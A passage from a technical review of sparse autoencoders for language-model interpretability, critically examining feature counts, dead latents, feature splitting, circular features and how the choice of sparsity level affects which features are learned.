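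They then paired each smaller-budget SAE's latents one-to-one with those of the 500M SAE, choosing the pairing that maximized total cosine similarity. They did this once with encoder directions and once with decoder directions. A latent has a consistent counterpart if it has the same partner in both pairings. The match is strict if both cosine similarities are also at least 0.7.

These are the results for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B. The loss and autointerp columns are for SAEs with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 80.

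| Training tokens | Loss recovered | Autointerp | Consistent counterpart | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5M | 0.979 | 0.815 | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25M | 0.985 | 0.833 | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50M | 0.985 | 0.835 | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| 500M | 0.987 | 0.821 | – | – |

Loss recovered is already close to its final value at 5M tokens, when almost none of the latents strictly match. The other models show the same pattern. Between 5M and 50M tokens, strict matches for BatchTopK SAEs rose from 1% to 18% on Qwen3-8B and from 2% to 15% on Pythia-160M. Strict matches for ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B started higher, at 28%, and reached 47%.

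The gap in reconstruction is larger than it looks, because good SAEs all score close to 1 on loss recovered. The fraction of loss not recovered is 0.021 at 5M tokens and 0.013 at 500M, so it is about 60% higher for the 5M SAE.

Autointerp scores don't rise steadily with data in this table, but the 0.014 drop from 50M to 500M tokens is smaller than the 0.016 difference Chanin needed to reliably tell two runs apart. Averaged over the four BatchTopK settings on Gemma-2-2B, SAEs trained on 500M tokens scored 0.032 higher than those trained on 5M, but only 0.003 higher than those trained on 50M. So more data probably helps a little at first, and some of the reversals in single settings may be noise.

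The consistent counterparts are weaker evidence of shared features than the 67% figure suggests. Ghosh and colleagues give three example pairs from ReLU SAEs, and in two of them the latents have the same index in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). With thousands of latents, this is very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights, so some of the agreement may come from that shared starting point. Latent 2782 also had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with its partner. In the third pair, the 5M latent responded to medical topics and its partner to mathematical expressions and code.

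The strict match rate may not be able to reach 100% either, because even SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds don't learn all the same features. Without knowing how often features match between two 500M SAEs, it's hard to say how far 29% is below the achievable rate.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from data and how much from training time. Ghosh and colleagues write that they used each selected activation once and kept the number of optimization steps fixed. These statements can't both be true with their batch size of 2,048, because using each token once gives about 2,400 steps for 5M tokens and 244,000 for 500M.

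They reported L0 but didn't calculate $F$. For one ReLU SAE with about 65,000 latents, L0 rose from 304 at 5M tokens to 378 at 500M with the same sparsity penalty. For another with 16,384 latents and a weaker penalty, it fell from 1,400 to 1,290. L0 is a per-token average, so these changes don't show whether $F$ rose or fell. They do show that SAEs with the same penalty can average different numbers of active latents if they are trained for different amounts.

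The choice of training data also affects the measurements. Farthest-point sampling picks activations that are far from those already picked, and at 5M tokens on Gemma-2-2B it selected activations with norms 29% larger than average. SAEs trained on them reconstructed worse but scored higher on autointerp in 79% of matched comparisons. Ghosh and colleagues present this as a trade-off between kinds of data quality. Sparsity may explain part of it, though, because sparser SAEs tend to score higher on autointerp, and the BatchTopK SAE built for an L0 of 80 had an L0 of only 51 when trained this way.

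### Why reconstruction doesn't certify a count

Squared error weights a feature by how much it adds to the variance, so missing thousands of rare features can increase the error less than missing a few common ones. In the example with 10,000 missing features, suppose every feature has the same strength when active and interference is negligible. The missing features then account for about 10% of the squared activation, so the FVU is about 0.1, which is good by current standards. The SAE has still missed 91% of the features, about the same share as most designs missed in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test.

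More data doesn't necessarily fix this. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data converges to the same dictionary as one trained on all of it, but only under four assumptions. One is that the training objective has a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents. The plane example violates this assumption under TopK with $k = 2$. In that example, an SAE trained on unlimited data could return either $F = 3$ or $F = 3.98$, depending on whether it found the three true directions or the right, left, up and down ones.

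### Dead latents

A dead latent has no share of the activation, so it adds nothing to $F$. This biases the count only if the latent was needed to represent a true feature. In the plane, where the correct count is $F = 3$, an SAE with three latents, one of them dead, gives $F = 2$ if the other two match true features. An SAE with six latents, three of them dead, gives $F = 3$ if the live ones match. The second SAE has a higher proportion of dead latents but a correct count, so researchers can't correct $F$ by scaling it up according to that proportion.

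Dead latents limit $F$, because it can't exceed the number of live ones. In the Pythia-70M layer where Bereska and colleagues found the highest count, about 36% of latents were silent. They ran more text until $F$ leveled off, but that can't reveal features that the SAE didn't learn during training.

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) offers an explanation for why latents die. For a fixed dictionary, each activation has an ideal code that minimizes the L1 loss. If many decoder directions overlap strongly, a tiny change in the activation can switch the ideal code from one set of latents to another. The encoder has only one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, so it would need very large weights to reproduce such abrupt changes. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that training instead pushes the affected latents' inputs below zero.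 The ReLU's gradient is zero there, so the latents get no training signal that could revive them.

Their remedy, the adaptive elastic net SAE (AEN-SAE), changes the loss to

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i w_i z_i + \lambda_2 \|\mathbf{z}\|_2^2$$

The weight $w_i$ is small for latents that are often active and large for those that are rarely active. This reduces shrinkage in established latents and suppresses spurious ones. All weights start at 1 and change only after a warm-up, to avoid killing latents too early. The last term makes the ideal code change smoothly, so that when the activation moves, the code moves at most $1/(2\sqrt{2\lambda_2})$ times as far. This bound is loose in practice, since the factor is about 35 at $\lambda_2 = 10^{-4}$, the value used on Llama 3.1 8B.

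Chaudhry and colleagues compared AEN-SAEs with TopK SAEs on synthetic data and two language models:

| Data | Latents | L0 | Dead: TopK | Dead: AEN | Variance explained: TopK | Variance explained: AEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, high overlap | 1,024 | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
| Pythia-70M | 4,096 | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia-70M | 4,096 | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
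| Pythia-70M | 4,096 | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

AEN-SAEs had fewer dead latents at every setting except the sparsest one on Pythia, but they explained less variance on both language models. On Llama at an L0 of 32, the AEN-SAE had almost four times as many live latents but explained less than half as much variance, so an SAE can keep more latents alive and still underfit.

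The TopK SAEs are also a weaker baseline than they appear, because they were trained without the auxiliary loss for dead latents that is standard in large TopK runs. TopK has no L1 penalty, so its dead latents are not a direct test of an explanation based on the L1 loss. The synthetic data do support the general idea that overlap matters, since TopK lost few latents when the true directions were independent and nearly all of them when the directions shared a large component.

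Chaudhry and colleagues say AEN-SAEs use their latents more evenly because highly active latents get a stronger penalty, but their formula for $w_i$ gives those latents a weaker one. The $\lambda_2$ term is a likelier cause, since splitting an activation equally between two identical latents halves the sum of squares. If so, some of the extra live latents could be near-copies that inflate $F$. Directions in the AEN-SAEs did overlap more than in the TopK SAEs on Pythia (0.63 compared with 0.33 at the 90th percentile, for an L0 of about 32), but they overlapped less on Llama. The paper's tables mark higher overlap at this percentile as better for Pythia and lower overlap as better for Llama, which favors the AEN-SAE both times.

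### What this does to the count

In the synthetic experiment, all 1,024 features were equally common and equally strong on average, so the correct $F$ is 1,024. The TopK SAE had about 24 live latents, which limits it to $F \leq 24$. The AEN-SAE had about 605, yet the explained variance of the two differed by less than 0.04. The component shared by all the directions accounts for about 41% of the variance in this setup, so a single latent could explain most of the 47% that the TopK SAE explains.

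The Pythia results at an L0 of 128 give something close to $F$ for a real language model. Chaudhry and colleagues report the entropy of the latents' firing rates as a fraction of its maximum, $\log 4{,}096$. The fraction was 0.755 for TopK and 0.899 for AEN. Exponentiating the entropies gives about 534 and 1,768 effective latents, respectively. $F$ also uses activation strengths, so these counts only approximate it. Treating them as $F$ would give this 512-dimensional layer a superposition ratio of 1.04 with TopK and 3.45 with AEN.

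The AEN-SAE had only about 10% more live latents, so dead latents explain little of that difference. Most of it comes from how evenly the live latents fired. We can't use reconstruction quality to choose between the counts either. The SAE with the better reconstruction gives the lower count, but it may have missed rare features, or the other SAE may have split features among several latents.

Wu and Zhu (2026) report a more extreme case in *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*. They trained an SAE on the vectors that two vision-language models send each other in place of text. Only 50 of its 4,096 latents ever fired across nine sets of reasoning problems, even though training included an auxiliary loss for dead latents and replaced dead ones early on. The reconstructions still had a cosine similarity above 0.9999 to the original messages.

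Wu and Zhu note that the messages may occupy only a few dimensions, that token positions may repeat, or that the SAE's training may have collapsed. They therefore do not conclude that the models communicate with a vocabulary of 50 features, and they call for runs with several seeds and comparisons with simpler methods such as principal component analysis.

Their reconstruction score is also a weak check on the count. It covers all 1,026 token positions in each message, but the meaning is concentrated in 18 of them. It also divides the error by the total size of the message, not by how much messages vary, so if most of a message is the same every time, an SAE can score very well by reproducing the constant part.

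### Structure left in the error

By 2024, researchers knew that widening an SAE reduced its error more and more slowly, apparently towards a floor above zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what the remaining error contains. Using published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they fitted a linear map to predict each SAE's error from the input activation. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. They called the predicted part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

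A linear map can predict the SAE's error, which would be impossible if the error were random noise. This suggests that the SAE reconstructs whole directions in activation space badly. Shrinkage alone doesn't explain this, because it would make the predicted error point the same way as the activation, and the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

As SAEs got wider at a fixed L0, linear error in the middle layers shrank while nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. Engels and colleagues inferred that the linear error contains most of the features the SAE hasn't learned yet. If so, wider SAEs would find more of these features and $F$ could rise, but the nonlinear error would remain.

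They tested this by training new SAEs on each part of the error from one Gemma-2-9B SAE. The SAE for linear error had an FVU of 0.54, and the one for nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59. Latents from the linear error also scored about five percentage points higher on autointerp. Both differences are in the predicted direction but small. The second SAE still explained 41% of the nonlinear error, so that error contains quite a lot of structure that the original SAE's $F$ doesn't include.

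Engels and colleagues kept the decoder fixed and searched for a better code for each activation, using the same number of active latents. This cut the total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so averaging counts over SAEs of different widths wouldn't cancel the bias.

More training data also didn't close the gap in the 2026 results of Ghosh and colleagues. Increasing it from 50M to 500M tokens raised loss recovered only from 0.985 to 0.987 in the BatchTopK SAE above, at a fixed width and L0. They didn't split the error into linear and nonlinear parts, so it's unclear whether the SAE learned new features from the extra data or only refined the ones it had.

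## What happens when the dictionary is too large or too weakly constrained?

An SAE with many latents and a weak sparsity penalty can overfit, memorizing its training activations and reconstructing them better than held-out ones. This is more likely when training passes over the same activations many times. SAEs for language models are usually trained on each activation only once, so they have little chance to memorize it. The SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 5 million tokens may be an exception. If the researchers kept the number of optimization steps fixed, those SAEs were trained on each activation about 100 times.

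Feature splitting, in which several latents divide up one feature of the model, can happen even with unlimited data. For example, a wide SAE might have separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on, where a narrower SAE has one latent for all weekdays. The separate latents can reconstruct activations on new text as accurately as on training text, so held-out error won't reveal the splitting.

The L1 penalty doesn't prevent the simplest kind of splitting, in which one latent is replaced by two with the same direction, each activating at half the original strength. The reconstruction and the sum of activations both stay the same.

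### How much splitting raises the count

Suppose $m$ latents with equal shares take the place of one latent with share $p$, and the total activation doesn't change. The latent's term in the entropy goes from $-p \log p$ to

$$-m \cdot \frac{p}{m} \log \frac{p}{m} = -p \log p + p \log m$$

The entropy rises by $p \log m$, which multiplies $F$ by $m^p$. If the parts are unequal, the effective number of parts replaces $m$.

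If four latents have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, splitting the largest into two equal latents multiplies $F$ by $2^{0.7} = 1.62$. $F$ rises from 2.56 to 4.16, although the language model hasn't changed.

| Latents split in half | Order 0 | Order 1 ($F$) | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2.56 | 1.92 |
| One with share 0.1 | 5 | 2.74 | 1.94 |
| The one with share 0.7 | 5 | 4.16 | 3.64 |
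| All four | 8 | 5.12 | 3.85 |

Splitting a latent affects $F$ a lot if the latent is common but barely if it is rare. Switching to the order-2 count doesn't help, because that count nearly doubles when the largest latent splits.

### Do counts level off as the dictionary grows?

Bereska and colleagues compare the problem to measuring a coastline, where a shorter ruler gives a longer result. To test whether $F$ also grows without limit, they trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on multi-task sparse parity, the same tasks as in their dropout experiment. Each input contains the bits for all three tasks and a marker that selects one of them.

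They then trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents, or 0.5 to 16 times the number of neurons, at L1 penalties of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. They repeated each setting with five random seeds and three SAEs per configuration. At a penalty of 0.01, the count kept growing up to the largest dictionary. At 0.1 or more, it leveled off as the dictionary grew. But a penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether, so only the plateaus at 0.1 and 1 are useful evidence of convergence.

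Bereska and colleagues attribute the growth at 0.01 to feature splitting, which is plausible. Some of the growth could also be memorization, because the SAEs trained for 300 passes over activations from at most 12,288 distinct inputs. Without a held-out error for the SAEs, we can't rule this out.

The plateau shows that extra latents stop changing the count once the penalty is strong enough, but not that the count is right. An SAE could split every feature several ways, and its count would still level off once finer splits no longer reduced the loss by much. The penalty would then determine how finely features are split, so a different penalty could give a different plateau. Bereska and colleagues chose the task because its structure limits the number of meaningful features, but they don't say what number the plateau should match.

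The result is even harder to apply to language models. Unlike the parity task, text probably contains a long tail of rare features, so a count that grows with width could reflect real features that a smaller SAE missed. In the width sweep on Gemma-2-2B, the number of latents that fire was still growing at a width of about a million. Bereska and colleagues measured Pythia-70M at only one width, so their count for that model might not be on a plateau.

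The strength of a penalty of 0.1 also varies across models. If one model's activations are ten times as large as another's, the same penalty is ten times weaker relative to the larger activations.

Bereska and colleagues accept that absolute counts depend on dictionary size, but argue that comparisons between networks remain valid if every SAE has the same configuration. The $m^p$ rule is a reason to doubt this, because the same kind of splitting can change the ratio between two networks' counts. Splitting a network's most active latent into two equal latents multiplies $F$ by 1.62 if the original latent has 70% of the activation, but by only 1.07 if it has 10%.

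### Features with more than one dimension

Splitting is especially likely if a feature needs more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such features by clustering the latents of GPT-2 SAEs by the similarity of their decoder directions. They then reconstructed activations using only the latents in one cluster at a time. The reconstructions from one cluster placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and those from others did the same for months and for years of the 20th century.

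A circle takes two dimensions to describe, but these could be two separate features. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation separates it into two parts that vary independently or two parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might fail this test by varying independently. The weekday circle passes fairly well, because knowing a day's horizontal coordinate tells you a lot about its vertical one.

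The models also use the circle. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and changed only the day's position on the circle, setting the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. But they found few other interpretable examples among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2 and weren't sure whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

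An SAE might split a circle because extra latents can reduce the loss. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and the SAE has the right, left, up and down latents from the plane example. A point at 45 degrees needs two of them, each at a strength of about 0.71, so the L1 penalty applies to 1.41 units of activation, compared with 1 for a single latent pointing directly at the point. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and the best possible code, adding that latent would reduce the loss at the point from 0.263 to 0.190.

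Adding more latents keeps lowering the loss, but by less each time. At a point halfway between two neighboring latents, the loss is 0.205 with eight evenly spaced latents and 0.194 with 16. Limiting the number of active latents creates a similar incentive, because using one latent for the circle instead of two allows another latent to be active for a different feature.

If the activations are spread evenly around the circle and $n$ evenly spaced latents cover it, then $F = n$. With 24 latents, the superposition ratio $\psi$ for the plane is $24/2 = 12$, even though the plane contains only one two-dimensional feature and so has no superposition. Splitting alone can therefore raise $\psi$ above 1.

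### Can common features crowd out rare ones?

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on circles like this one. Each latent fired on a short arc, and together the latents covered the circle. Adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly until there were dozens of them. Higher-dimensional spheres could take at least 10,000 latents before the loss leveled off.

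They worry that an SAE will use its latents this way instead of learning rare features. They model training as choosing how many latents $n_i$ to give each feature. The frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\beta > \alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so the number of features found per latent shrinks towards zero.

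In one simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$, only the most common feature had more than one dimension, and an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features. If all features are equally strong when active, the correct $F$ is about 25, and missing the rarest 97 million features hardly changes it. But the most common feature has 38% of the activation, and spreading that evenly over the other 97 million latents would multiply $F$ by more than 1,000.

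This extreme case may never occur in practice. When Michaud and colleagues let the radius vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss for both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs leveled off after about twice as many latents as the feature has dimensions, which is enough for one latent in the positive direction and one in the negative direction of each dimension.

The encoder is a likely reason. A latent needs a threshold to fire only on a short arc, but a threshold that works at one radius fails at another. For example, a latent that fires when the activation extends more than 0.92 along its direction will fire within 23 degrees of that direction at radius 1 and within 63 degrees at radius 2. At radius 0.5, it never fires.

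Real features probably vary in strength. Engels and colleagues found that the weekday circle's radius changes with intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) later counted 9 latents for days, 16 for months and 10 for years in the SAE that Engels and colleagues studied. At two latents per dimension, a three-dimensional cone would need about six. The SAE therefore splits these features somewhat, but it uses far fewer than thousands of latents for each.

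Michaud and colleagues also looked for near-parallel decoder directions in Gemma Scope SAEs and found few. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbor, but in the one SAE they examined closely, each of those neighbors was dead and so didn't add to $F$.

They leave open whether real SAEs have $\beta < \alpha$. They estimate $\alpha$ to be 0.5 to 0.7 from Gemma Scope latents, whose firing rates fall with rank at slopes of $-0.57$ to $-0.74$. This looks like a mistake, because the slope in their model is $-(1 + \alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative. A negative $\alpha$ would mean that common features don't crowd out rare ones. But the firing rates are weak evidence, since latents may fire at different rates from the model's features.

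### Does the L1 objective cause splitting?

Dalili and Mahdavi make the stronger claim that the standard objective drives an SAE to split every feature with more than one dimension. They support it with a geometric bound and an optimization argument.

The bound concerns a feature of dimension $d$ and length $t$, in an SAE that can use at most $k$ latents for it at once. If $k < d$, the number of latents needed to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ is at least

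$$N \geq C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle with one active latent at a time, and allowing negative activations, an error of 10% of the radius takes 16 latents and an error of 1% takes 158. Allowing two active latents reduces this to two latents and no error. SAEs for language models typically have dozens of active latents per token, so geometry alone doesn't force them to split a circle.

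The optimization argument is therefore the important one. It starts from $d$ orthogonal latents that span the feature exactly. The L1 penalty makes each active latent fall short by the same amount, so the combined error is $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as each latent's shortfall. In the circle example, the two latents each fall short by 0.1, so the combined error has length 0.141. A new latent activates if its correlation with the error exceeds 0.1. A latent at 45 degrees meets this condition, and adding it lowers the loss, so the orthogonal latents can't be the best solution if the SAE has a spare latent.

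The theorem shows that splitting can lower the ideal loss, but not that training will always produce it, so it proves less than Dalili and Mahdavi conclude. The loss stays flat while the spare latent rotates towards the new direction and falls only after the latent begins to activate, so gradient descent has no slope to follow until then. The proof also assumes a fixed radius and the best possible code for every activation, which a real encoder may not be able to compute. Michaud and colleagues' SAEs stopped adding latents when the radius varied, so the encoder's limits matter.

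### Subspace-aware autoencoders

Dalili and Mahdavi's remedy is the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), which uses groups of directions in place of single latents. It works as follows:

1. The encoder computes $r$ numbers for each group. They can be negative, because there is no ReLU.
2. The SAE keeps the $s$ groups whose numbers form the longest vectors and sets the others to zero.
3. The decoder adds up the $r$ directions of each group it kept, weighted by the group's numbers.

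A circle can then fit in one group with $r = 2$, with no extra penalty for using both directions at once. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty on the singular values of each group's combined encoder and decoder, which discourages a group from using more directions than its feature needs. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution puts the whole feature in one group when there is a single feature of fixed radius, one group is active, $r$ is large enough and the penalty is small enough.

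The comparison of SASA with standard designs used layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with the same data and number of tokens for each. Absorption here means that a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over its role, so less absorption is better.

| SAE | Autointerp | Mean absorption | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.831 | 0.114 | 0.993 |
| BatchTopK | 0.840 | 0.192 | 0.993 |
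| SASA | 0.833 | 0.046 | 0.989 |

SASA more than halves absorption, with slightly worse reconstruction. The experiments also included ReLU, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs, which had more absorption, but those SAEs explained 100% of the variance to three decimal places. That suggests they were much less sparse, so they aren't a fair comparison.

Dalili and Mahdavi also claim that SASA needs less data, because its reconstruction was close to or better than that of published SAEs trained on twice as many tokens. This is weak evidence, because a standard SAE might also have done well with half the tokens. Ghosh and colleagues had found that reconstruction in standard SAEs improves very little even with much larger increases in data.

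The most direct example of reduced splitting is a group of six directions in the GPT-2 SASA that responds to days, months, years and seasons. The standard SAE had 35 latents for days, months and years. But counting the group as one feature could be an undercount, because Engels and colleagues found separate circles for days, months and years. Six directions also can't span the 14 dimensions that Dalili and Mahdavi found are needed to capture 90% of the variance in GPT-2's activations on temporal words.

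They didn't calculate $F$, but one could, using the length of each group's vector as its activation. Merging 35 latents that together have 2% of the activation would lower $F$ by at most 7%. Splitting would cause a large error in the count only if it affected many features or very common ones.

Dalili and Mahdavi offer some evidence that it is widespread. They clustered the decoder directions of standard SAEs and divided the size of each cluster by the number of principal components needed to capture 80% of its variance. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral 7B. But even orthogonal directions, none of which is redundant, have ratios above 1 (1.25 for ten directions and 1.5 for six). The GPT-2 result still suggests some redundancy, but the Mistral result is close to what unrelated directions could give.

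### Why split latents can look more meaningful

Splitting can both raise semantic coherence and inflate the count. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle. Latents pointing right, left, up and down can reconstruct all seven, but each fires on three or four neighboring days at different strengths. An SAE with a separate latent for each day is much easier to describe, because "fires on Monday" predicts one latent's activations almost perfectly, and the tokens that latent promotes might all be spellings of one word. If the days are equally common, $F$ is 4.0 with the four latents and 7 with the seven, although the model has one two-dimensional feature in both cases.

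Seven separate latents leave out the order of the days, which a model needs to work out what day is two days from Monday. They may still be the better description for some purposes, because the days in GPT-2 form seven separate clusters with nothing in between. But Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B places "very early on Monday" closer to Sunday on the circle, so positions between the days can also have a meaning.

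Average autointerp scores can rise even if no latent becomes clearer. Suppose 60 latents score 0.9 and 40 score 0.6, for an average of 0.78. If each of the 60 clear latents splits into two equally clear ones, the average rises to 0.825. The SAE then appears to have more features, and more meaningful ones on average, even though it has found nothing new.

How often this happens in practice is uncertain. SASA's autointerp score was almost the same as those of the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, so grouping directions together did not clearly change it. This suggests that autointerp is a poor way to detect splitting.

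Bereska and colleagues suggest looking for latents that always activate together, perhaps across the nested dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE. This would catch exact duplicates but miss the weekday latents, because the Monday and Tuesday latents don't have to fire on the same token. Clustering by decoder direction, as Engels and colleagues did, is more likely to find them, since neighboring days on the circle have a cosine similarity of about 0.62.

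## What happens when the sparsity setting selects the wrong features?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that some values of an SAE's L0 are incorrect. If the L0 doesn't match the average number of features active on a token, the SAE can still reconstruct activations well, but its latents will be mixtures of features. Researchers usually train SAEs at several L0 values, plot reconstruction error against L0, and treat both the sparser, less accurate SAEs and the denser, more accurate ones as valid compromises.

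### Two correlated features

In a simple example, two orthogonal features each have strength 1. Feature 1 is active alone on 40% of tokens, both features are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the remaining 20%. Feature 2 never appears without feature 1, so the two are correlated. Tokens have 1.2 active features on average, but the SAE has two latents and can use only one per token.

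If the latents point along the two features, the SAE perfectly reconstructs every token that has feature 1 alone. When both features are active it loses one of them, for a squared error of 1, so the average error is 0.4. Now rotate latent 1 towards feature 2 by an angle $\theta$, far enough that it handles every token. The average error becomes

$$0.4\,\sin^2\theta + 0.4\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The first term is the new error on tokens with feature 1 alone, and the second is the remaining error on tokens with both features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a rotation of about 34°, which gives an error of 0.154, close to the minimum of 0.153 at about 32°. The mixed latent cuts the error by more than 60%, even though it matches neither feature.

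The rotated latent handles every token, so latent 2 never fires. Using both latents can reduce the error further. If latent 1 stays on feature 1 and latent 2 points halfway between the features, every activation lies exactly along one of the latents. The error and the FVU would then be zero, even though no latent points along feature 2.

Selecting the wrong features can lower or raise the effective-feature count $F$. It is 1.89 when the latents match the features and both may fire at once. It falls to 1 with the rotated latent and rises to 1.97 with the zero-error dictionary.

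### Too few or too many active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a version for any number of features. If some tokens have more active features than the SAE is allowed active latents, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the reconstruction error, because tilting a latent slightly towards a dropped feature always reduces the error. They tested this with five features, each active on 40% of tokens. They started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8 instead of the true average of 2, and training moved it away from that solution.

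Which features got mixed depended on their correlations. When one feature was correlated with the other four, the latents for those four gained a component of it with the same sign as the correlation. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of a Harry Potter feature because the two rarely occur together.

The proof doesn't explain the negative components. In it, the error always falls when the latent gains a *positive* amount of the dropped feature, however the two are correlated. It also predicts mixing between independent features that sometimes co-occur, but the experiments found none. The decoder bias, which the proof leaves out, is a likely reason for both differences. Suppose a latent fires whenever feature $i$ is active, and no latent covers feature $j$. The bias can supply the average amount of $j$ on tokens without $i$, so the best amount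 of $j$ to add to the latent is

$$P(j \mid i) - P(j \mid \text{not } i)$$

This is positive, zero or negative depending on the correlation, as in the experiments.

A larger test used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active at once. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered all of them. At 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct, while at 5 every latent was affected. The SAE trained at 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. Researchers who compared the two on a plot of error against sparsity would therefore choose the wrong dictionary.

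Mistakes from a low L0 are also hard to undo. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began training an SAE at an L0 of 2 and raised the L0 to 11, many latents stayed wrong, whereas the SAE learned the correct features when they began at 20 and lowered it to 11.

In *Position*, which mainly proposes scoring SAEs by how well separate training runs agree, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) also report errors on both sides of the correct value. In their main synthetic set-up, where each sample combines eight known features, a TopK SAE recovers these features less well when $k$ is too small or too large, although reconstruction keeps improving as $k$ grows. They attribute the loss at small $k$ to inconsistent representation of concepts, and the loss at large $k$ to ambiguity about which latents to select.

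Having more latents than features creates a similar ambiguity, because several latents can match one feature about equally well. With 160 latents for 80 equally common features, Song and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.95 between the true directions and their best matches. Recovery was close to perfect, but any near-copies among the 80 extra latents would still inflate $F$.

### Finding a suitable L0

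The true number of active features isn't known for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for a sign of mixing in the decoder. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions overlap. Their measure is the average absolute cosine between all pairs of the $m$ decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)\right|$$

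To use it, researchers train SAEs at a range of L0s and look for the L0 where its value is lowest. In the toy model with 50 features, the minimum was at the correct L0 of 11, and it stayed roughly there when the features had to share 40 dimensions.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and sparse probing worked best near the same value. The agreement is fairly good evidence because $c_{\text{dec}}$ uses only the decoder, while sparse probing depends on the encoder. But for layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range above 200 that included its lowest point. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend using the measure to rule out L0 values that are clearly too low, not to find an exact optimum.

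They estimate that a suitable L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is 200 to 250, but most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100. Korznikov and colleagues compared random baselines with SAEs from the same layer that have more than twice as many latents, and even those SAEs had an L0 of only 160.

The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width. An SAE with 25 latents can't represent all 50 features of the toy model, and its best L0 was close to 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. This makes Sarkar and Deka's width sweep harder to interpret, because it kept L0 similar while width grew 64-fold. If wider SAEs need a higher L0, at least some of the SAEs in the sweep had the wrong L0.

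A single L0 may not suit every latent. Judging by their decoder directions, some latents on layer 12 seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0.

Using $c_{\text{dec}}$ also relies on the model's own features barely overlapping. When the features are three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, the correct dictionary has $c_{\text{dec}} = 0.5$, but a dictionary with latents pointing right, left, up and down has 0.33. These dictionaries differ in width, so this isn't quite the comparison the measure is meant for. Still, if a model places related features close together, the correct dictionary could look worse.

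### Hedging and absorption

Both wrong dictionaries in the two-feature example correspond to known problems. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes one of them, hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents mixes features. An SAE with only one latent would learn the rotated direction at 32°, because reconstructing both features imperfectly reduces the error more than reconstructing one of them well.

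In one example, researchers added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and continued training. The new latent came to respond to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of this CSS direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute that pages use to link to stylesheets. Before the addition, the "rel" latent had apparently represented part of the missing CSS feature.

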